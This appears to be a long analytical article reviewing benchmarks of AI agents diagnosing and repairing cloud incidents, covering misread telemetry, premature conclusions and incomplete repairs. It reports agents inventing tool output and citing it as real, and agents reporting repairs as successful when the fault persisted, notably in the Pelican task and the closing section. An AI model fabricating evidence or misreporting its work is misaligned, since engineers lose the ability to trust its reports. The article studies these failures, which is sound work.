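In CloudIR-Bench, Tran and colleagues gave models only a title and a short summary of each incident and asked for the root cause and the mitigation. They then sorted the answers of GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 by hand. They call any factual error in the content a "hallucination", not just invented telemetry.

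| Main problem in the wrong answers | Root cause (276 wrong of 375) | Mitigation (278 wrong of 375) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 84 (30%) | 177 (64%) |
| Faulty reasoning | 73 (26%) | 29 (10%) |
| Declined to answer | 16 (6%) | 6 (2%) |
| Other | 103 (37%) | 66 (24%) |

The models rarely declined to answer, even though a summary often doesn't contain enough information to identify the cause. Mitigations were even harder to identify, because they depend on what a particular team did to a particular system. In the 2022 incident in which Google customers could not attach files, the engineers switched off attachments and rolled back a configuration change. The model gave an answer that would fit almost any incident, saying that the engineers had found the cause, implemented a fix, kept users informed and held a review afterwards.

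Unlike these models, an agent can run another command to fill a gap in its information, but it is in a similar position when the telemetry it needs is missing or it decides not to look.

*Log-Insight* (2026) reports that telling models to use only the evidence provided is not enough, because they still drew on what they had learned in training when the evidence was ambiguous. This observation comes from a diagnosis tool tried on 11 incidents at one organisation and is not a measured rate, but it fits the CloudIR-Bench results.

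### Tool results that no tool returned

In the ReAct loop, the program that runs the tools should supply their results, but sometimes the model writes a result itself. In the Waterloo judge's illustration, a model writes that it cannot call its tools and will assume that the log shows "ERROR: connection refused". Its final answer then treats the assumed message as real log output.

GPT-5, the judge, found this failure in 7.1% of ReAct runs and 5.6% of runs with a plan. Models that answered at once had no tools, so their 0% rate means little. The judge looked for phrases such as "I'll assume", so it would probably count a result made up without such a phrase as invented evidence instead. But the figures also include runs in which the assumption did not appear in the conclusion.

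Runs with assumed results were at least 29 percentage points less likely to have a valid path, both in the ReAct loop and with a plan. They were more likely to find the right fault in the ReAct loop, but much less likely to do so with a plan. Differences between models may partly explain these mixed results, since the Qwen models were prone to errors of this general type but were also among the most accurate. With a plan, more than two thirds of the runs with assumed results also had a technical error, such as reaching the step limit.

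A developer can catch assumed results more easily than misread ones, because the program that runs the tools records every call. If an agent cites output from a command that is not in the record, the output is not real.

Agents also call tools that do not exist. In tests by Cornacchia and colleagues, agents called `fetch_data`, `k8s_get_pods` and `plot_metric`, although the instructions listed the available tools. In 28 runs, an agent asked for the logs of a service called "service-name", a placeholder it should have replaced with a real name. The program returns an error in such cases, so the mistake is visible at once, but agents often repeated the same call.

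Invalid calls made up 4.6% of tool calls in successful runs and 23.2% in failed ones. Cornacchia and colleagues see this as strong evidence that misusing tools harms the diagnosis. It probably does, since each invalid call uses a step and returns no data. But a failing diagnosis could also lead to invalid calls, because an agent that has lost track of the problem may be more likely to repeat a bad call.

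### An accurate summary of the wrong analysis

When a controller and an executor share the work, the controller can go wrong even if nobody invents anything. Suppose that in the port example the controller writes, "Find the service whose error rate rose most after 02:10." The executor's code instead counts all error messages since midnight. The search service, which logs harmless errors around the clock, comes out on top, and the executor reports, "The search service has the most errors." This is true. But the controller takes it as the answer to its own question and starts looking for a fault in search. (The example is invented.)

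Kim and colleagues call this error misattributed evidence. They found it in 3.4% of steps, with rates ranging from 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. OpenRCA's controller can't catch the error because it never receives the executor's code.

This is a share of steps, so the share of runs affected can be much higher. If each of 11 steps had a 3.4% chance of this error, independently of the others, the share of runs with at least one would be

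1 − 0.966¹¹ ≈ 0.32

or about 32%. The real share is lower if the errors cluster in a few runs. Still, a single error of this kind can be costly, since the controller bases its later instructions on it.

Mismatches between instruction and code were far more common (18.8%). Many evidently did not lead the controller to misunderstand a result, perhaps because the code crashed or the difference didn't matter.

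Better communication between the two agents would not solve the larger problem of misreading. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no communication errors but still misread data in two thirds of its runs.

### When more telemetry makes the answer worse

The Waterloo researchers tested whether an agent with more data makes fewer mistakes. They withheld one kind of telemetry at a time and measured how accuracy changed, averaged over the model's first one, two and three explanations.

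Without metrics, models became worse at locating the fault, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, they became worse at naming its type, by up to 13 points. This makes sense because a metric belongs to a particular component, while a log message often describes in words what went wrong.

Models often did better without traces. The share of valid paths rose by up to 28 points, and the share of fully correct explanations by up to 6 or 7. The researchers noticed that models with traces focused on which service calls which and neglected other connections. Two services that never call each other can still fail together because they run on the same machine, and a model that follows only the calls will miss this. Traces also produced so many alerts that they obscured rarer, more useful signals.

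Traces might still help with diagnosis if they were filtered better. The models never saw the traces themselves, only alerts from a program that flagged unusual response times and status codes. Riddell suggests giving the model a short statement, such as one naming the service where requests are slow, instead of a long list of trace alerts.

Cornacchia and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing four agents, each with basic tools that return raw telemetry and then with extra tools that summarise or analyse it. Two agents were single models. The other two were teams of three models, in which one reasoned, one ran commands and one objected to mistakes. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent's first choice was the faulty service.

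| Agent | Performance faults, basic tools | Performance faults, extra tools | Configuration faults, basic tools | Configuration faults, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 50% | 65% | 100% | 80% |
| o1 alone | 30% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Team, all GPT-4o | 20% | 41.7% | 0% | 80% |
| Team, o1 as reasoner and GPT-4o | 70% | 100% | 60% | 80% |

All four agents improved on performance faults. For o1 alone, the amount of tool output it read fell from about 52,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 10,000, and Cornacchia and colleagues credit the shorter input with reducing hallucinations. The benefit is less clear for configuration faults, where both single agents already had perfect scores with the basic tools and GPT-4o did slightly worse with the extra ones. A summary of telemetry doesn't help to find a wrong setting, which is often a single value in a file. The experiment covered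 only two faults of each kind, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

A second opinion from the same model is not a dependable safeguard. With basic tools, the team of three GPT-4o models did worse than GPT-4o alone on both kinds of fault, even though one member's job was to spot mistakes. Every member could read the whole conversation, so the cause was not the missing information that hampers OpenRCA's controller. The teams also called nonexistent tools more often.

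### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An agent can cite invented evidence and still name the correct fault. In the Waterloo study, inventing evidence was not among the four failures most clearly linked to wrong answers, which were fixating on one explanation, repeating the same steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily and ignoring later contradictions. The scoring may partly explain this, since an agent could invent evidence for one explanation and get credit for another in the same run. Riddell warns that a correct guess with a false justification can waste engineers' time or lead them to a repair that causes new problems.

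The models in these studies all have successors, which may well misread logs and invent evidence less often, but higher accuracy alone would not prove that they do. *DataTrace* (November 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents on faults in data pipelines, the chains of programs that move and transform a company's data. It counts a correct answer as a lucky guess if the agent found less than half of the relevant evidence. Lucky guesses were more common among more capable models, except on the hardest cases, where agents mostly failed. The trend held when the researchers set the threshold at other values from 40% upwards. Data pipelines are not cloud services, but an agent diagnosing either could recognise a familiar pattern and answer before finding enough evidence.

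## Why do agents stop investigating too early?

An agent can correctly interpret every log line it reads and still misdiagnose the fault because it stops before reaching the relevant ones. Clark and colleagues saw this in all the agents they tested when they inspected the SREGym runs. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault, which the researchers call a greedy approach.

In the invented port example, calls to user-service go to the wrong port, and a container of the search service happens to restart. An agent could stop investigating too early in this situation.

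1. The agent lists the containers. Those of user-service look healthy, so the restart of search is the only anomaly in the list.
2. The agent writes, "Search is crashing, which causes the errors at the front end."
3. It looks up the front end's error rate, sees a steep rise and takes this as confirmation. But the rate would rise in the same way if any other service behind the front end had failed.
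4. It submits the diagnosis. It has not written down a second possible cause, and it has not opened a trace of a failed log-in, which would have led to user-service.

In the ReAct loop, the explanation the model writes in step 2 stays in its context at every later step, and the loop doesn't require the model to consider alternatives.

Agents can stop investigating too early even after running many commands. The SREGym agents typically ran some twenty or more before their first change. Step limits don't explain much of the problem, at least on OpenRCA, where Kim and colleagues found that agents ran out of steps in only 4.1% of runs. Agents mostly submitted an answer while they still had steps left.

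The greedy approach often works. If a system has one fault and is otherwise healthy, nearly every anomaly results from that fault, so the first one is a reasonable place to start. The approach works less well in a system with odd settings and temporary disturbances unrelated to the incident.

### A missing variable and a wrong password

One SREGym scenario uses Astronomy Shop, an imitation online store. The fault is a missing environment variable, a named setting that a program reads when it starts. The front end needs this variable to send requests to other services.

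Stratus noticed that a different component had a low memory limit, named this as the cause and raised the limit, which did not help. Claude Code blamed Jaeger, the software that collects the store's traces. Neither agent inspected the front end in any run. (This is the account in the paper's text. The caption of its illustration names Codex instead of Claude Code.)

Stratus was right that the memory limit was low, but Clark and colleagues mention low limits as an example of something that was there before the fault, when the store was working. An agent could have ruled the limit out by checking what had changed. The real fault was a variable missing from the front end's settings, so there was no wrong value to notice. To find it, the agent would have had to know that the variable belonged there or compare the settings with an earlier version.

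In another scenario, an invalid password is set on Valkey, an in-memory database, so a service that depends on it can't authenticate and crashes. The agents did come across evidence of this fault, but they often blamed the crash on a lack of memory because the containers had low memory limits here too.

The agents had also seen the results of two connection attempts. Before the service starts, a small helper container checks whether the database accepts network connections, and this check passed. The service then failed to connect to the database. When a database is reachable but rejects its client, the problem is more likely to be credentials than memory. In one run, the agent mentioned `requirepass`, the command that sets the password, several times as a possible cause but then settled on memory.

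The two explanations lead to different predictions, which the agent could have tested. When a container exceeds its memory limit, Kubernetes normally kills it and records the reason. If there is no such record, the memory explanation is unlikely. The agent could have tested the other explanation by trying to log in to the database with the service's password.

Clark and colleagues conclude that agents treat the first plausible abnormality as a signal to stop, then interpret later evidence as support for it. They base this on reading the records of runs and don't report how often it happened, so the two cases only illustrate the failure.

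### How noise lowers the rate of correct diagnoses

When there is noise, a greedy agent has more chances to stop at a wrong diagnosis. In SREGym, every combination of agent and model made fewer correct diagnoses when the researchers added noise in the form of brief disturbances.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnoses, no noise | Correct diagnoses, noise | Mean time to diagnosis, no noise | Mean time to diagnosis, noise |
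|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 292.5 s | 314.0 s |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 176.4 s | 218.1 s |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 114.0 s | 170.5 s |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 674.5 s | 656.4 s |

Each percentage comes from 270 runs. Three of the pairs lost 10 or 11 percentage points, or nearly 30 runs each. The drop for Stratus with Kimi K2.5 is only six runs and could easily be due to chance.

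Under noise, the three pairs with the large drops took longer to reach a diagnosis and ran slightly more read-only commands before their first change (Claude Code's average rose from 21.3 to 23.9). But they evidently didn't do the work needed to tell the noise from the fault. In several runs, the agents found evidence of the real fault and dismissed it because it had no connection with the disturbance they were investigating.

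One way to tell SREGym's disturbances from the actual fault is to wait, because the disturbances soon end by themselves while the fault persists. An agent that checked again a few minutes later would often find the suspicious container healthy and users' requests still failing.

With noise, Claude Code's diagnosis accuracy fell from 81.4% to 62.8% on the 43 new SREGym scenarios that resemble those of older benchmarks, but rose from 38.5% to 51.3% on the 13 scenarios with kinds of failure unique to SREGym. The rise was from 15 to 20 correct diagnoses out of 39, and chance is the most likely explanation because there is no obvious reason why noise should help.

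The ten-point drop comes from tests in SREGym, where the noise consists of simple disturbances such as short crashes and bursts of load on a machine, so it is not an estimate for production systems. Clark and colleagues point out that the noise leaves out sharp swings in traffic, partial network failures and resources that run out gradually. Their largest application has 40 services, while companies such as Netflix and Uber run thousands. A larger system has more harmless anomalies at any given moment, which would probably make the greedy approach less reliable.

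### Skipped components, and symptoms taken for causes

Kim and colleagues measured four errors on OpenRCA that belong to this part of the work.

| Error | Share of 1,675 runs | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a relevant component or metric | 63.9% | 53.7% (Solar Pro 2) | 73.5% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Taking a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 34.2% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 45.4% (GPT-5 mini) |
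| Relying on one kind of telemetry | 26.9% | 12.2% (Solar Pro 2) | 39.3% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Not checking a finding against another source | 18.6% | 11.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 35.4% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

Agents skipped components and metrics even though their instructions listed them. Some looked only at processor load, for example, and never at the network. Agents that used only one kind of telemetry mostly used metrics and did not open the logs or traces. The models in the Waterloo study became worse at naming the type of fault without logs, and the same may be true of these agents.

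An agent that mistakes a symptom for the cause, like one that blames the front end in the port example, has looked in a relevant place but stopped before tracing the problem to its source.

The figure in the last row of the table is probably too low. An agent that relied on a single kind of telemetry can't have checked its finding against another kind, so at least 26.9% of runs should count as lacking a cross-check. The model that classified the runs may have treated the two errors as mutually exclusive.

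Skipping something relevant also doesn't always ruin a diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most perfect diagnoses (12.5%) and skipped something relevant in 68.4% of its runs. Solar Pro 2 skipped least and had 5.7% perfect diagnoses. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but searching more widely is clearly not enough to get the diagnosis right. Kim and colleagues saw the same when they made Claude Sonnet 4 write a hypothesis for each group of metrics. On 70 incidents from the Bank service, the model looked at more kinds of data but misread them about as often as before and did not get meaningfully better at finding the cause.

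In a larger study, *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 runs by nine agent designs on an imitation railway booking site, using the models Qwen 3.5 Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each incident, they traced the path the fault had taken from service to service. For four of the designs, they then compared this path with where the agent had looked. In successful runs, the agent stayed on the path and used each result to choose its next query. In failed runs, it moved on to unrelated services, repeated shallow queries or left decisive evidence unused. Accuracy fell as the path from fault to symptom grew longer.

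In one example, the agent reaches the faulty service at step 37 and stays there until step 40, but never opens its metrics, where a single query would have found the evidence. It then rechecks the symptom and names the affected service as the cause.

### Evidence that does not change the diagnosis

To choose between two explanations, an agent needs a test whose result depends on which of them is true. Suppose the agent in the port example suspects that user-service has crashed. It can check whether the user-service containers are running, because a crash would have stopped them and a wrong port would not. Counting the errors at the front end wouldn't help, because either fault would produce them.

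Language models are not very good at choosing tests that could prove their guesses wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) measured confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's guess, in eleven models. It compared how often each model proposed tests that fit its current guess with how often it proposed tests that went against it. Models with more of this bias solved fewer tasks. Recent models that reason at greater length showed less bias and did much better, so cloud studies that used older models may overstate the problem today.

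Choosing better tests would solve only part of the problem, though, as *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) found in a study of scientific reasoning. Its agents ran experiments on organisms to find a hidden fault. Only 24.1% of their 6,596 experiments could separate the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2% for experiments chosen at random. But because the agents ran many experiments, 91% of sessions included at least one that could separate the two. In those sessions, the agents named the right fault only 30% of the time.

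The organisms are very different from cloud services, but the Valkey case follows the same pattern, as do some observations in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a benchmark of recorded Kubernetes faults. Its agents sometimes retrieved the relevant evidence but gave it too little weight, or continued an investigation that no longer fit what they had already established. The paper bases these observations on an exploratory reading of failed runs and gives no counts.

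*Cloud-OpsBench* also describes agents that stopped early and were right. In one case, the labels on a service's containers did not match the labels Kubernetes uses to route the service's traffic. The agent correctly named this mismatch but had never compared the two sets of labels. An oracle that scores only the answer would give this diagnosis full marks, but an engineer who has to approve a repair would still need to make the comparison.

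Telling a model to look for contrary evidence has mixed effects. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a hypothesis before they searched a collection of documents, then tested an instruction to seek evidence against the leading hypothesis. Opening more contrary evidence did not consistently go with higher accuracy. With the instruction, a Qwen model opened contrary evidence more often and its accuracy rose by 23 percentage points. A GLM model's accuracy rose by 30 points, though it opened hardly any more contrary evidence. A MiniMax model opened more contrary evidence, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

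### Which failures go with wrong answers?

In the Waterloo study, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, four reasoning failures had the clearest link to wrong diagnoses: anchoring (fixing on one explanation too soon), stalled repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence, and failure to update (keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts).

The researchers compared runs with and without each failure. Let *p*₁ be the share of correct answers among runs that contain the failure, and *p*₀ the share among runs that don't. Then

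risk difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

relative risk = *p*₁ / *p*₀

Suppose the judge finds anchoring in 100 runs, of which 15 are correct, and no anchoring in another 100, of which 35 are correct. The risk difference is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20, so correct answers are 20 percentage points less common with anchoring. The relative risk is 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43, so a correct answer is 57% less likely with anchoring. Both numbers are useful because the success rate without a failure limits how far the failure can lower it. If models solve only 4% of incidents without the failure, the drop can't be larger than four points, even if every run with the failure ends in a wrong answer.

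For each of the four failures, the rate of correct answers was more than 15 percentage points lower when the failure was present than when it was absent (risk difference below −0.15), or more than 45% lower in relative terms (relative risk below 0.55). This held for the location of the fault, for its type and for the two together.

These numbers show an association that may not be causal. Hard incidents may lead to both stalled reasoning and wrong answers. Weak models may also be prone to both. Llama 3.2, the smallest model in the study, showed anchoring and similar failures more often than most. The failures also occur together, with about five of the 16 in a run on average, so other failures may account for some of the gap associated with anchoring. Finally, GPT-5 labelled the runs, and it may have been more likely to label an explanation as settled on too soon when the explanation looked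 wrong.

Stalled repetition more plausibly causes failure, because a model that repeats itself until it reaches the step limit never gives an answer. The association was stronger when models had to plan first, and the researchers suspect that making a new plan sometimes prolonged the stall.

Such associations can be misleading. In the Waterloo study, runs that blamed the component showing a symptom were correct *more* often. The researchers attribute this to their scoring, because a run could get credit for one of its three explanations while another blamed a symptom. We therefore can't tell from this study how much harm comes from mistaking a symptom for the cause.

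To show that a failure causes wrong answers, researchers have to reduce the failure and see whether the answers improve. Lu and colleagues did this with a prototype that adds checks to existing agents. On two other benchmarks, it made the failures less common and raised the share of correctly located faults by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, the model and the benchmark. This is better evidence of causation than the Waterloo associations. But the prototype targeted unused evidence, misread evidence and unsupported reasoning at once, so we can't attribute the gain to any one of them.

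### Correlation and cause in real incidents

Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, uses Claude when Claude itself breaks down. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), a talk at the QCon London conference, Palcuie described a mistake that Claude kept making.

When a language model processes a prompt, the servers store intermediate results in a KV cache so that they don't have to repeat the work for every new word. If the cache is lost, they suddenly have to process many prompts again. On Palcuie's graph of such an incident, the number of requests roughly doubles when the errors appear, and later requests and errors fall together.

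Each time Palcuie showed Claude this kind of graph, Claude answered that request volume had increased and that the service needed more servers. But the lost cache had caused the extra requests, so this is another case of mistaking a symptom for the cause. Two lines that rise together fit both explanations. Checking whether users had really sent more requests, or whether the cache had failed first, would have helped to tell them apart.

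Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions fixes this case, but Palcuie expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in the many situations that no note covers. Another worry is that new colleagues would believe the capacity explanation immediately. If so, requiring a person's approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because that person may not have a better explanation than the agent's.

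Palcuie says Claude is also "very jumpy" about root causes when it drafts post-incident reports. It picks one cause, such as a code change, where experienced engineers see several things that had to go wrong together. Benchmarks do little to expose this because many, including OpenRCA, give each incident a single correct answer.

This evidence is one engineer's recollection, without counts or a comparison between models. Still, Palcuie works for the company that makes Claude and so has little reason to exaggerate Claude's faults. The talk also includes an incident in which Claude did the opposite of stopping early.

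On New Year's Eve, the service for Claude Opus 4.5 began to return errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, with the help of a file that describes how a request travels through Anthropic's systems. Within seconds, Claude found an unhandled exception in the code that processes images. It could plausibly have stopped there, but the code had been live for weeks without trouble, so it looked at the failing requests, each of which contained exactly 22 images. They came from about 200 accounts, which had all started sending such requests that evening. Claude then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period with the same e-mail pattern, most of which had never sent a request. It concluded that the errors were a side effect of fraud. Palcuie would have reported a bug to the API team and looked no further.

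## Which parts of a repair do agents leave undone?

An agent that finds the real fault can still leave the repair unfinished. In the port example, one edit to the forwarding port lets users log in again, and the alerts clear within minutes. But more work remains after the edit, and agents often skip it.

### What is left to do once users can log in

For the fix to last in the port example, the agent must correct the repository as well as the running copy. Other systems get their settings from a start-up script or a configuration manager (a program that regularly resets machines to a declared state), so a restart or reset can also undo the repair. The outage then returns, perhaps weeks later, when the people on call have forgotten the cause.

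A complete repair includes undoing temporary changes. During an incident, an engineer may switch off a health check or slow down background work so that users' requests get more of the disk. Such a change can be sensible for a short time but harmful if it is left in place. Some leftovers were there before the agent started work, left by the incident itself or by someone who tried to fix it earlier.

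A repair also involves neighbouring components. If the agent stopped a second database server to repair the first, it has to restart the second and confirm that both hold the same data.

A repair also includes completing the incident record. According to *Incident Roles*, from the software company GitLab, the person leading an incident should not consider the immediate work complete before filling out the incident summary. *After the incident*, from 2i2c, a nonprofit that runs computing services for researchers, lists what belongs in the report, including the actions taken, their outcomes, the time of the fix and how the team verified it. If the record stays open, the next engineer on call may investigate an outage that is over, or mistake a new outage for the old one.

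### Three pass rates from InfraBench

InfraBench tests several of these duties with its functional, durability and cleanup checks. The table gives the results for all 18 agent-model pairs, each of which tried every task three times.

| Kind of check | Passed | Pass rate | Source of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional (the system works now) | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% | Several tasks |
| Durability (the repair survives a restart or reset) | 131 of 162 | 80.9% | A job scheduler and a disk array |
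| Cleanup (nothing stale remains) | 189 of 486 | 38.9% | A job scheduler and a data-sharing system |

The table's rows cover different checks on different tasks, so the percentages (91.5% worked at first, 80.9% survived a restart and 38.9% ended tidily) do not follow one set of repairs over time. The durability row rests on just three checks per round of attempts. Two test whether the job scheduler still works after its machines reboot and after Puppet, its configuration manager, reapplies the settings. The third tests whether an artificial delay on a disk returns after a reboot.

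The results in the cleanup row are even more uneven. Agents passed 1 of 54 cleanup checks on Pelican, the data-sharing system, and 188 of 432 (43.5%) on Slurm, the job scheduler. The overall cleanup pass rate could be very different in a benchmark with two other cleanup tasks.

In the Slurm task, "cleanup" also covers a wide range of problems. Each attempt had eight cleanup checks. Three look for stray configuration files left by a software package, one check per machine. Three more test whether a setting still limits the scheduler to two jobs, and the last two look for an old maintenance setting that starves the program that runs the jobs. Many engineers would call removing a two-job limit part of the repair. Gao and colleagues sorted the checks by keywords in the checks' names and reviewed the result by hand. They regard this as a stopgap until the writers of each task label the checks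 themselves.

None of the first 15 pairs that Gao and colleagues analysed removed the stray package files. If the three later pairs didn't either, all 188 passes came from the other five checks, which tested whether agents corrected bad settings. Agents would then have passed about 70% of those checks (188 of 270, with five checks in each of 54 attempts).

All 18 pairs left some cleanup undone in at least one attempt. The problem affects strong models too. Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, had the highest average score in InfraBench but failed at least one check in 8 of its 36 attempts. Its task averages imply that six of the eight were its attempts at Pelican and Slurm. The other two involved the Ceph storage system.

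### A hidden entry in a storage cluster

Ceph keeps several copies of each piece of data on different disks. When a disk fails, Ceph makes new copies elsewhere. In one InfraBench task, part of a Ceph cluster is degraded, and the visible problem is in the rules that decide which disks hold which copies. Agents generally find and correct these rules.

Another problem is the `osd_recovery_sleep_hdd` entry in the cluster's configuration database, because it makes a disk pause between recovery operations. Users may not notice it, but when a disk fails, Ceph takes longer to replace the lost copies, which makes it more likely that another failure will destroy data in the meantime.

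Of the 18 pairs, 15 left such a hidden entry in place in at least one attempt. Correcting the placement rules doesn't remove the entry, and a pause produces no error message pointing to it. An agent could find it with one command, `ceph config dump`, which lists the settings stored in the configuration database. Gao and colleagues observed more generally that agents working on clusters often stop once the surface checks pass. This resembles the way agents end a diagnosis at the first plausible anomaly.

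Three pairs, using Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, passed every check of this task in all three attempts. The two Gemini models came eighth and eleventh in the overall ranking, while Claude Fable 5, which came first, apparently missed the entry once. A good overall score doesn't guarantee thoroughness, though three attempts per pair are too few to rank models on it.

### The Pelican incident

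The Pelican task is based on a real incident at a university computing centre. Research institutions use Pelican to share data. A server called an Origin holds the data, caches keep copies, and a registry stores the key that identifies each Origin. Staff at the centre had rebuilt a machine that ran an Origin. The rebuilt Origin used a new key, but the registry still held the old one, so the system no longer trusted the Origin and clients could not fetch any data.

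To repair this, the agent has to make the registry accept the new key and get the cache and the routing service working again. It also has to close the incident by clearing a marker that shows operators that a key mismatch is still unresolved.

The task has 15 checks, several of which catch shortcuts. One confirms that the Origin uses its new key, since restoring the old key would also end the mismatch. Another checks for a plain web server that serves the file without going through Pelican. The program also fetches a file as a client would and compares its contents with the original.

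Some agents saw that the registry listed the Origin as "approved" and stopped without comparing the keys. They missed that the approval was still for the old key, and reported success although they had not fixed the original fault.

Other agents corrected the key but made another machine unreachable, so clients still could not fetch data. These attempts received credit for the corrected key but lost points for the unreachable machine. A pass/fail oracle would have given them the same score as agents that never touched the key.

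The strongest agents passed 14 of the 15 checks. Clients could fetch data again, but the incident marker was still there, so the incident would have looked open to the centre's operators. Agents left the marker in place in 53 of 54 attempts. The exception was one of Grok 4.5's three attempts, which closed the incident completely.

Gemini 3.5 Flash never solved this task, even in an attempt that ran for 1,630 steps and used 60 million input tokens.

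The marker also accounts for about half the score, because InfraBench gives more weight to checks that few attempts pass. The marker check has a weight of 1 − 1/54 + 0.1 ≈ 1.08, roughly as much as the other 14 checks together, so an attempt that misses only the marker scores about 0.50. That is much too harsh from the point of view of researchers who want their data, but it is easier to defend for a team that uses the marker to decide whether someone must keep working on the incident.

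### Did the instructions mention cleanup?

It seems unfair to call this an omission if the instructions never mentioned the marker. That depends on their exact wording, little of which is public. Gao and colleagues have posted task packages, which include the instructions the agent sees, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. These packages cover only five of the 12 tasks, and neither Pelican nor Slurm is among them.

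The August 2026 version of the InfraBench paper is unclear about whether tasks explicitly ask for the work that agents leave undone. Gao and colleagues write that agents leave behind "exactly the residue the task asks them to remove", which suggests explicit instructions, but elsewhere they call the neglected duties implicit. The benchmark's design fits the second description better, because agents can't see the policy that determines which long-term checks apply to each task.

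A repair request can imply tasks that it doesn't state. Someone who asks for a working job scheduler wants one that still works after a reboot, and an agent with administrator rights can check what happens at start-up. The Ceph entry is similar, because a cluster that recovers slowly is not fully repaired.

The Pelican marker and the stray package files are harder to judge. An engineer who is new to a company might well ask a colleague before deleting an unfamiliar log entry, since deleting it could destroy evidence. The agents in InfraBench had nobody to ask, because no person intervenes during an attempt. Unless the instructions mentioned the marker, the 53 failures are better evidence of missing local knowledge than of carelessness.

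Agents given written rules can still leave work incomplete. vibrantlabsai's *ITSMBench* gives an agent a written policy and tests it on 53 office IT tasks, such as setting up accounts and equipment for a new employee. A program compares the final database with the correct one, and a model judges whatever the database can't show. In one run, the agent handled the conversation perfectly but registered the new employee's laptop at the wrong site. The model passed the conversation, and only the database comparison revealed the mistake.

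When vibrantlabsai ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 15 of these tasks, it solved none. The test setup caused much of this failure. If the agent asked a question like "shall I proceed?" in ordinary text rather than with the messaging tool, the program treated its turn as over, and this ended 8 of 14 episodes early. After the developers changed the setup so that the agent could resume, it finished all 15 episodes and its score rose from 0 to 0.33. An agent may therefore leave a step undone because the software around it stopped too soon. The agent still failed two thirds of the tasks, even though it had the policy and reached the end. Not all of these failures are omissions, since one wrong entry is enough to fail a task, and the figures come from a small test by the benchmark's own developer.

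### More reports, hardly more repairs

Agents sometimes leave out the repair itself. SRE-Marathon, the benchmark with overlapping faults, records every call an agent makes. As the number of active faults grew, most agents wrote many more reports but made hardly any more changes to the system.

The clearest figures come from the runs with the model Kimi K2.5. A simple ReAct agent's report calls rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per two-minute turn, while its read-only calls rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. ORBIT, which Tian and colleagues built to carry its plans over between turns, went from 13.3 report calls per turn to 152.2. No method averaged more than 5.3 system-changing calls per turn in any ten-minute period. Keep-agent, which combines alert-grouping software with one model call per turn, reached that peak, but only 1.8 of the 5.3 calls succeeded. The rest failed or broke the benchmark's rules.

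The report counts are weak evidence that models are more inclined to report than to act. The benchmark encourages reporting, since reports don't count toward the limit on actions, a diagnosis earns credit only if the agent reports it, and most repair tools require the agent to name an incident it has already reported. Agents also have more to report when there are more faults. In ORBIT, ordinary program code files an incident for each new signal before the model does anything, then publishes a status for every open incident at the end of the turn.

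Some agents had the diagnosis and the tools for a repair but did not use them. ORBIT correctly grouped alerts for 77% of the faults but never attempted a repair. When it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna instead, it passed repairs to a helper agent that never submitted a patch. Keep-agent, which had the highest overall score, found the exact cause of 34% of the faults with Kimi K2.5 but then took no action on the faulty service. Lack of time may explain some of these omissions, because the benchmark removes each fault so soon.

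Other faults go unrepaired even though the agent tries to fix them. Of the ReAct agent's 46 actions, 44 targeted faults that it never repaired. It had usually found the right service but applied the wrong remedy. In one run, Claude Code identified the faulty service, tried two configuration changes that did nothing, and then proposed a patch that the benchmark rejected. At minute 52, it tried the correct remedy, which was to return to the previous version. The benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the remedy could take effect, so the attempt counted as no repair.

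The ReAct agent did much better with fewer faults to repair. It repaired 50% of faults in short runs with five faults, 18.3% with ten, and 0.6% in the long runs, which had about sixty. Tian and colleagues caution that the short runs also differed in other ways. Probably an important difference is that faults in the short runs stayed open until the end, so the agent had time for a second and third try.

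## Why do agents report repairs that did not work?

An engineer who reads "service restored" usually moves on to other work. If users still can't log in, the outage continues until someone complains or a new alert fires. A false report of success can therefore waste more time than an honest report that the agent could not fix the problem.

### Four ways to report a failed repair as a success

In the port example, Kubernetes forwards calls for user-service to port 9999, but the program listens on 9090. An agent can make a false claim about this repair in at least four ways.

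The simplest reason is that the agent doesn't check whether the repair worked. The agent restarts user-service, Kubernetes returns `deployment.apps/user-service restarted`, and the agent writes "service restored". That message only confirms that Kubernetes accepted the command. Programs without a language model can make the same mistake. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues included Runbook, a rule-based program that runs one scripted action per incident and marks the incident as resolved at its next turn if the action succeeded. Runbook repaired only 2.4% of the faults (still the highest rate of any method in the main runs), so many of its "resolved" marks were probably wrong.

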